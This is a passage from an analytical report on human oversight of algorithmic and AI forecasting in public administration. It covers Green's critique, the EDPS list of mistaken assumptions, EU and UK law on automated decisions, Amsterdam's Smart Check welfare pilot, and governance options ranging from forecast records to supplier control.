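Green first finds that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. Explaining the system may not help, because in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green adds that checking a prediction is often harder than making one, so an agency that buys a system because it outperforms its staff gives those staff a harder job than before.

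His second finding is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. One of his examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which a judge saw a defendant's reoffending score before sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such scores as long as judges used their discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify those changes.

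Oversight can also shift blame from the people who sell or adopt a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief had chosen to use a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

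The survey shows how policies are written better than it shows how common each approach is. Green did not draw a random sample, and a quarter of the documents concern two controversial kinds of American tool. The AI Act was still a draft when he wrote, and the British and American rules described above did not yet exist. His second finding is also hard to test, since nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a system had they been unable to promise human review. He proposes shifting the main responsibility for oversight from individual reviewers to institutions.

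Some of the newer rules address part of his criticism. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires human reviewers who have authority and support. None of the newer rules requires an agency to prove that its reviewers help.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reached similar conclusions in its *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The paper lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. Seven concern how people and systems work together, including the beliefs that explanations improve oversight and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The other three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

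From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, so on paper they had the power that Article 14 requires. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

When England's schools closed in 2020, the exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

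These cases show that each assumption can fail, but the EDPS picked them for that purpose, and they do not show how often the assumptions fail. Its most practical suggestion is that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should design safeguards as if the system were deciding alone. This is close to the SCHUFA ruling, although the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law.

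The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. If quality means only accuracy, a reviewer who judges less accurately than the system may be unable to provide meaningful oversight, however carefully they work.

### Reasons other than accuracy

Oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Under Article 14, it is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Defenders of human review also appeal to dignity, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision, and they can argue that experiments on accuracy don't test whether review serves these purposes. A claimant who loses her income may reasonably want a person to have considered her situation, even if a machine would have been right slightly more often.

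The argument is strongest for contestation, where somebody must be able to hear an objection and change the result. That person can be useful without being a good forecaster. For example, if a claimant shows that the agency has confused her with her sister, the reviewer can see that the score is worthless.

Accountability also requires a person to answer for a decision, and that should be the person who made it. Detroit's investigators answered for a decision that their superiors had made. A law that puts a junior official's name on every output may make it harder to hold anyone senior responsible.

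Dignity is more difficult. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual questions, and Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Both could be right. An official doesn't need to improve on the score to answer the ethical question of whether a family's hardship justifies continuing to pay them while the agency investigates. But whether the claim contains an error is a factual question, and it is less clear how a less accurate human answer would honour anyone's dignity.

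Review that is only for show does not respect anyone's dignity, because it leads people to believe that someone considered their case when no one did. Review can also lower accuracy. In the earlier example, the reviewer lowered it from 97% to 90.4%, so giving everyone a human decision meant that 66 more people in every thousand got the wrong one. These reasons for human involvement therefore justify having people who hear objections, weigh hardship and answer for the system, but they are a weaker case for having someone second-guess every score.

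### A benefits officer with a better score

Suppose a benefits officer decides whether to suspend a claimant's payments while the agency investigates a possible overpayment. A score estimates the chance that the claim is wrong. The agency once investigated a random sample of claims in full, so it knows that following the score gives the right answer in 90 of every 100 cases. The officer alone is right in 80, and the officer's mistakes are independent of the score's. As in the flood example, the score is right in 18 of the 26 cases where they disagree, so an officer who knows nothing else about a case should follow the score every time.

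How would the law treat an officer who did that?

When the AI Act's duties start to apply, the officer could comply fully. The officer understands the score's record and limits, can interpret a score of 60, is aware of automation bias and has a working override button, which Article 14 never requires the officer to use. The article warns against relying on a system automatically or too much, but an officer who has looked at the evidence and chosen to rely on the score is doing neither.

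Under the GDPR, a court would probably treat the decision as solely automated. Suspending a benefit clearly has a legal effect, and the officer draws strongly on the score and never changes a result. European regulators have long said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. SCHUFA concerned a score from an outside company, however, so a court would have to decide how far its reasoning extends to an agency that builds its own. If the decision is solely automated, the agency would need a national law that authorises the practice and provides safeguards, because the exceptions for consent and contract hardly fit a public benefit. The officer's conduct could therefore satisfy another EU law on oversight and still count as no human involvement under the GDPR.

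In Britain, the officer would probably fail the test of meaningful involvement too, especially because the decision rests entirely on profiling. The agency could still go ahead if it told claimants what it had done and let them raise objections with a person. If the claim was for a disability benefit and the score used health records, the agency would face the stricter rules for sensitive data.

An agency might try to avoid all this by telling the officer to disagree with the score more often, which would make the statistics show more human involvement. But if the officer overrode the score in five of the 26 disagreements, without any special insight into which five, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 88%, and about two more claimants in every hundred would get the wrong result.

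A better way to pass both tests is to have the officer contribute facts and values that the score lacks. The officer could telephone claimants before suspending their payments, ask about a missing payslip and consider whether they could pay the rent without the money. The officer's involvement would then be real, but these steps would take time, and the agency may have bought the score to save time.

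The British safeguards allow the agency to postpone that conversation until someone complains. The officer would then review far fewer cases and see new evidence in each one. But claimants have to know that they can object and be able to do so. Suppose the agency has wrongly suspended 100 people, 50 of them object, and 40 of those are reinstated after showing payslips. The other 60 would remain suspended, 50 of them because they never objected.

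## Governance options and the evidence for each

An agency can control its predictive systems even if its benefits officers only make scores less accurate when they second-guess them. Most of that control has to come from what the agency does before a case arrives and after its outcome is known. There are seven main options, and several work much better in combination.

### Proof before use

Under Green's proposal, an agency could not use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions until it had justified it in writing and the public, or a body answerable to the public, had approved the justification. Some uses would fail at once because they cross a red line, meaning that they are unjust however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the task in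 question, and its code and training data are open to inspection. The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests. The answers suggest who should decide:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

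An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. An agency whose reviewers lowered accuracy from 97% to 90.4% would then find this out before relying on them. When Green wrote, no policy required such tests.

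Green models the approval stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance there, city departments that want a surveillance technology must publish a report on it, discuss it at an open city council meeting and win the council's approval.

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had been doing by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city chose a type of model that people can inspect and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte both approved.

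Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch citizenship, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch citizens, 14 of them wrongly. The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-citizens, but a flag on a Dutch citizen was more likely to be a mistake (40% compared with 33%), so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch citizens. The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, a choice about values that testing could not settle.

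Engineers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In mid-2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem. The model's earlier bias also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners. The city ended the pilot that November.

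The live pilot caught what earlier tests and approvals had missed, so agencies should probably run one in addition to the laboratory experiments that Green proposes. But this pilot could have been more informative. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center account, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The model also flagged too many people, which was probably easy to fix. Its threshold was too low for real applicants because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

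Amsterdam provides less evidence about democratic approval because councillors did not vote on the pilot. They learned of it in the month it was due to start. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with valuable input. Both accounts can be right, since the city removed age and some other variables after hearing the Participation Council's views, then went ahead against its advice.

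A binding vote might have saved the roughly €535,000 Amsterdam spent, but it might also have left the city's caseworkers unexamined. While testing the model, the city discovered that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. It now relies on those caseworkers again. Critics of the decision object that governments hold algorithms to a standard they do not apply to people. Testing the existing process in the same way would address this objection. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

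The city had projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year. If it had worked, those savings would have repaid the project in under three months, so cost was not the main obstacle.

A language model's forecasts of an invasion cannot be tested rigorously, because companies rarely publish the training data and there are too few comparable invasions. Under Green's table, a foreign minister would then have to rely on human analysts alone, even if the AI forecast better and even though the analysts could not pass the test either. Amsterdam never faced this difficulty, because Smart Check turned out no better than the city's caseworkers. A government could reasonably accept a good record on related questions as partial evidence.

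### Limits on use

Some red lines are already law, such as the EU's narrow ban on predicting crime from profiling alone. A government can also allow prediction for one purpose and forbid it for another. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If that system made a mistake, the city would send an unnecessary letter, whereas a mistake by Smart Check could send an investigator to someone's home.

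The case for bans rests more on principle than on measured results. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because nobody can establish it until it has happened. Weerts still finds it hard to say whether governments should give up on uses such as fraud detection.

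A ban prevents any good the system would have done. A ban on scoring families for child protection would have ruled out the American trial in which giving social workers access to a score cut children's hospital visits for injuries by about 30%. Defenders of bans can reply that red lines should cover only uses that would be wrong even with perfect accuracy, and that governments should use trials to decide on the rest.

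A milder limit lets AI advise on irreversible decisions but not make them. Senior British officials already seem inclined to follow it. For the Alan Turing Institute report *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) presented 16 of them with a fictional election-security crisis. The officials thought intelligence produced with AI was a good reason to investigate further but not enough by itself to justify high-stakes action.

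An advisory system can still cause harm. Smart Check's advice led to more investigations, which are a burden in themselves, even though three employees in turn had to consider a flagged case before the city refused anyone money.

A stricter, two-key rule would let the government act only if the AI and an official both favour acting. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the official 80%, whether or not action is justified, and their mistakes are independent. The government would then act in only 2% of the cases where it shouldn't, compared with 10% if it followed the AI alone. But it would fail to act in 28% of the cases where it should, again compared with 10%.

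Requiring human approval can prevent a mistaken action, but it can also delay a necessary one. That trade-off is good for a missile strike and terrible for an evacuation, because deaths in a flood are as irreversible as deaths in a bombed school. A law that reserves "irreversible decisions" for people would therefore have to specify whether it is meant to prevent wrongful action or failure to act.

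### Keeping a record

Before each decision, an agency could log the AI's forecast, the official's own forecast, and the probability at which the official would act, then score everything once the outcome is known. The official should enter that threshold before seeing the AI's forecast. Officials in the town by the river could then no longer see a forecast of 8%, raise their estimate of the losses until 8% justified an evacuation, and say they were following the forecast.

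The best evidence that keeping records works comes from hurricane forecasters, whose records show how many miles less accurate they are than DeepMind's model and at which task they should still trust themselves. Intelligence agencies already have some of the procedures they would need to keep such records. *ICD 203*, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, requires each agency to evaluate its analytic products regularly against common standards. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended making probabilities and forecasts part of analysts' ordinary methods. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), may make forecasting easier to accept by presenting it as a supplement to techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario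 planning.

Hughes and colleagues' interviewees suggested using AI to estimate how accurate past assessments were. This could give an agency a baseline for its analysts' accuracy without years of waiting.

Logging takes little effort, but one ministry will struggle to learn much from its own log. A ministry with 50 important questions a year would need seven years to detect a realistic difference in skill. Ten such ministries that pooled their records would need about eight months, although linked questions would make the evidence weaker than it looks. Suppliers often replace their models, so each entry should name the model version, and an agency should run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

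Records cannot show how well rejected options would have worked, and experiments may not either. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says in its 2023 guide *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* that structured experiments on whether AI helped analysts were less useful than it had hoped, partly because there may be too little data for a statistically significant result.

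The most likely obstacle is that officials do not want a record of forecast accuracy that could embarrass them. This reluctance helped to end the American intelligence agencies' prediction market. Officials could also keep their scores high by asking easy questions, so an outside body could choose some of the questions. An agency could publish how often its forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on came true without disclosing what it asked.

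The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who thinks one percentage point of extra forecasting accuracy would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given what the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost. That is true only if better forecasts would have changed leaders' decisions, which is far from certain.

### More than one forecaster

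A minister who cannot check an AI's forecast can compare it with forecasts from other AI models. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that the forecast is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of the three models gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on about 73 questions, and they will be wrong about once in every 730 times they agree. If instead six of each model's ten mistakes are on the same questions, because the same false news reports misled all three, and the rest are independent, they will agree on about 88 questions and be wrong on six of them. The minister would see the models agree more often but would have less reason to trust the answers they agreed on.

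Language models learn from much the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one popular set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Test questions are not forecasts, but the result suggests that buying models from several suppliers may not make their errors independent.

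It can be better to add a worse forecaster who makes different mistakes. If two forecasters do not lean consistently too high or too low, the average of their forecasts has an expected squared error of

(s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂) / 4,

where s₁² and s₂² are their own squared errors and r is the correlation between those errors. Let the AI's squared error be 1. Averaging it with an equally good AI whose errors correlate with its own at 0.8 gives 0.9. Averaging it with a team of analysts whose squared error is 1.5, but whose errors correlate with the AI's at only 0.2, gives about 0.75. The analysts are clearly worse than the second AI and still improve the forecast more.

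Weather services get this kind of benefit by running physics-based models beside AI ones. A foreign ministry has no equivalent physical model, but it could compare an AI that reads public news with analysts who read secret intelligence, and use the forecast records to check how often both are wrong on the same question. In the exercise that Hughes and colleagues ran, officials trusted AI more when a source that people could interpret supported it. This is sensible unless the AI had already used that source, because then they would be counting the same evidence twice.

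The extra AI forecasts should be fairly cheap compared with a good human team, so a ministry would probably reserve the team for its most important questions.

### Telling ministers how unsure the AI is

*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the UK government, sets out two scales that British intelligence analysts already have for conveying doubt. The Probability Yardstick matches probability ranges to seven standard phrases, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% or more). A separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence describes how sound the basis for a judgement is, and can also indicate how easily new information might change that judgement.

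Neither scale was designed for AI. A 12% chance of invasion would reach the foreign minister as "highly unlikely", which covers roughly 10% to 20%. For the town by the river, the analyst's 15% chance of a flood and the AI's 8% would both be reported as "highly unlikely", since that is the closest range to 8%, yet the town should evacuate at 15% but not at 8%. The guidance recommends words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a number would look too precise. That reason doesn't apply to an AI with a long record of calibrated forecasts, so ministers should see its number beside the phrase.

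The confidence rating remains useful even when the probability is well estimated. If a 12% forecast could easily become 40% after tomorrow's satellite pictures, a minister may want to wait a day before deciding.

Hughes and colleagues suggest fitting AI into this system by having analysts reduce a model's technical measures to its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two into one rating that informs the usual scales. Everyone would get a plain assessment, with technical details available to those who ask. Ministers could have a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes meeting. A formal scheme would accredit the AI systems.

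The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the two British bodies that commissioned the report, have an obvious use for such advice, but the evidence behind it is thin. It comes from interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and from the exercise in which 16 officials responded to outputs from an imaginary system. The officials scrutinised AI-based intelligence more strictly than they would other kinds, and trusted AI to detect events more than to explain their causes. Those with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one participant knew too little about AI to feel able to decide. The researchers did not measure whether better communication led to better decisions, so a briefing that made officials comfortable with a bad forecast would have looked successful.

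Governments also disagree about whether to mention the AI. ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) required American agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI had produced or substantially influenced what they were reading, unless security prevented it. Hughes and colleagues would not label every use, because details of a tool could lead ministers to give it too much weight and neglect other sources. A reasonable compromise is to mention the AI whenever removing its contribution would change the assessment.

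The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require assessments to draw on all available and relevant information, which is an argument for including the best forecaster. But they also require assessments to refer readers to the evidence behind each judgement, which analysts cannot fully do for an opaque forecast. Analysts could instead refer readers to the forecaster's record, as the flood official would when explaining a decision to stay.

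These measures would require little more than some training and staff time. Sceptics worry that busy ministers will not absorb the information. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled to understand key statistics and charts. Having an expert in the room, which participants in the exercise considered essential, may be more realistic than hoping that every minister will learn statistics.

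### Keeping analysts able to forecast

Harford argues that the process of making a forecast can be worth more than the forecast itself. Someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking involved in drafting it, however good the result. A good scenario exercise is also valuable as a process, because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the future in a structured way. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A ministry that buys all its forecasts would lose these benefits, and its accuracy scores would not show the loss.

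The simplest remedy is to have analysts lock in their own forecasts on a sample of questions before they see the AI's. The ministry doesn't have to act on these weaker forecasts, so the only burden is the analysts' time. Ten analysts each making five half-hour forecasts a week would spend 25 hours in total, less than one full-time job.

Direct evidence of skill loss among government forecasters is hard to find, but a result from medicine is worrying. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% a few months afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some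 of the drop. Still, if experienced doctors can lose skill within months, analysts probably can too.

New recruits may be worse off because they never acquire the skill. Dstl describes how firefighters and surgeons make fast decisions by recognising situations similar to ones they have experienced. Someone who has only reviewed an AI's answers has fewer such experiences to draw on. It is less clear how much of this intuition war forecasters ever had, since wars are rare and feedback on forecasts of them is poor.

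If a risk-scoring system fails, an agency could fall back on a simple formula that it owns and understands, rather than relying only on human skill. If the probation service adopted a complex model, for example, it would lose little accuracy by switching back to its traditional formula for a few weeks. There is no equally good simple substitute for language models in forecasting public events, so practised analysts are more valuable there. An agency could test its fallback by switching the AI off for a day every few months.

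The best reason for a finance ministry to keep paying analysts who forecast less accurately than its AI is that they make different mistakes. Averaging their forecasts with the AI's therefore improves accuracy, and comparing the two helps to identify forecasts that need another look. This advantage will shrink if analysts learn forecasting from the same AI, or secretly consult it before recording forecasts that are meant to be unaided.

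### Who controls the supplier

All these measures work only if the agency can find out what its system does and keep it running, which requires some control over whoever built the system.

Public registers are the lightest form of control, and their usefulness depends on what they contain. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still described the model as better than staff at judging applications and fairer to almost all groups. It gave no results from the pilot, so a resident who relied on it would think the city had abandoned a successful model.

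The right to audit a system is more powerful. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code, ran the journalists' tests on confidential records and returned only totals, which let outsiders examine the model without seeing anyone's file. The journalists had to trust the city's figures. A similar arrangement could work between a government and a company. ODNI's directive required American intelligence agencies to make their AI auditable, audit it periodically and enter each model in a central registry, though they could waive some minimum safeguards.

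A state can also run its own models. Amsterdam could be so open about Smart Check partly because it had built the system itself, and the European weather centre runs and publicly evaluates its own AI. Building a leading general language model would cost far more than either. A ministry could spend less by renting the model and owning the scaffold, the software that guides the model through its research. It could then change suppliers without losing its records or procedures.

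The dispute between the American government and Anthropic shows that state control can conflict with supplier control. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026). An agency that depended on Claude for its forecasts would have needed a fallback at once, a day before the war with Iran began.

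The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on one designation, finding that it violated free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found enough support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown.

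On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

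Each side has a serious argument about control. A government that relies on a company's forecasts runs the risk that the company will alter or withdraw the model. If the estimated chance of invasion rose from 12% to 40% after an update, the ministry might be unable to tell whether the risk had risen or only the model had changed. It is also awkward for an unelected company to decide what an elected government may do.

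The main oversight laws exempt much military and intelligence work, so a supplier's conditions may be one of the few outside limits on it. If a government can blacklist any company that sets conditions, the remaining suppliers will have good reason to set none. A state-run model would not solve this either, because ministers could pressure its operators to produce forecasts that suit them.

Legislators could set the limits on use, so that the limits do not depend on a contract, and a body independent of both ministers and suppliers could test the models. That body would need access to secret work and enough expertise to understand it. Weather forecasting shows that public institutions can evaluate AI openly and well, but a weather service has little reason to hide its results.

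### The options compared

The table shows which condition of control, tracking or tracing, each option mainly serves. Tracking means that decisions respond to human reasons and to the facts, and tracing means that someone who understands the system is accountable for it.

| Option | Condition it mainly serves | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional oversight | Tracing, because leaders must justify the system before using it | Moderate for live trials, from one well-documented city; weak for democratic approval |
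| Limits on use | Tracking of moral reasons, by excluding unacceptable uses | Weak; mostly arguments from principle |
| Forecast records | Epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to judge when to rely on the AI | Strong for weather; weak for rare events and rejected options |
| Several forecasters | Tracking of facts, by exposing errors that one system would miss | Good where methods differ, as in weather; weak for similar language models |
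| Standards for conveying uncertainty | Epistemic access for ministers | Weak; interviews and one small exercise |
| Retained human skill | Ability that matches the official's authority | Suggestive for skill loss, from medicine; weak for the remedies |
| Control over suppliers | Causal power to change, stop or replace the system | Weak; individual cases without comparisons |
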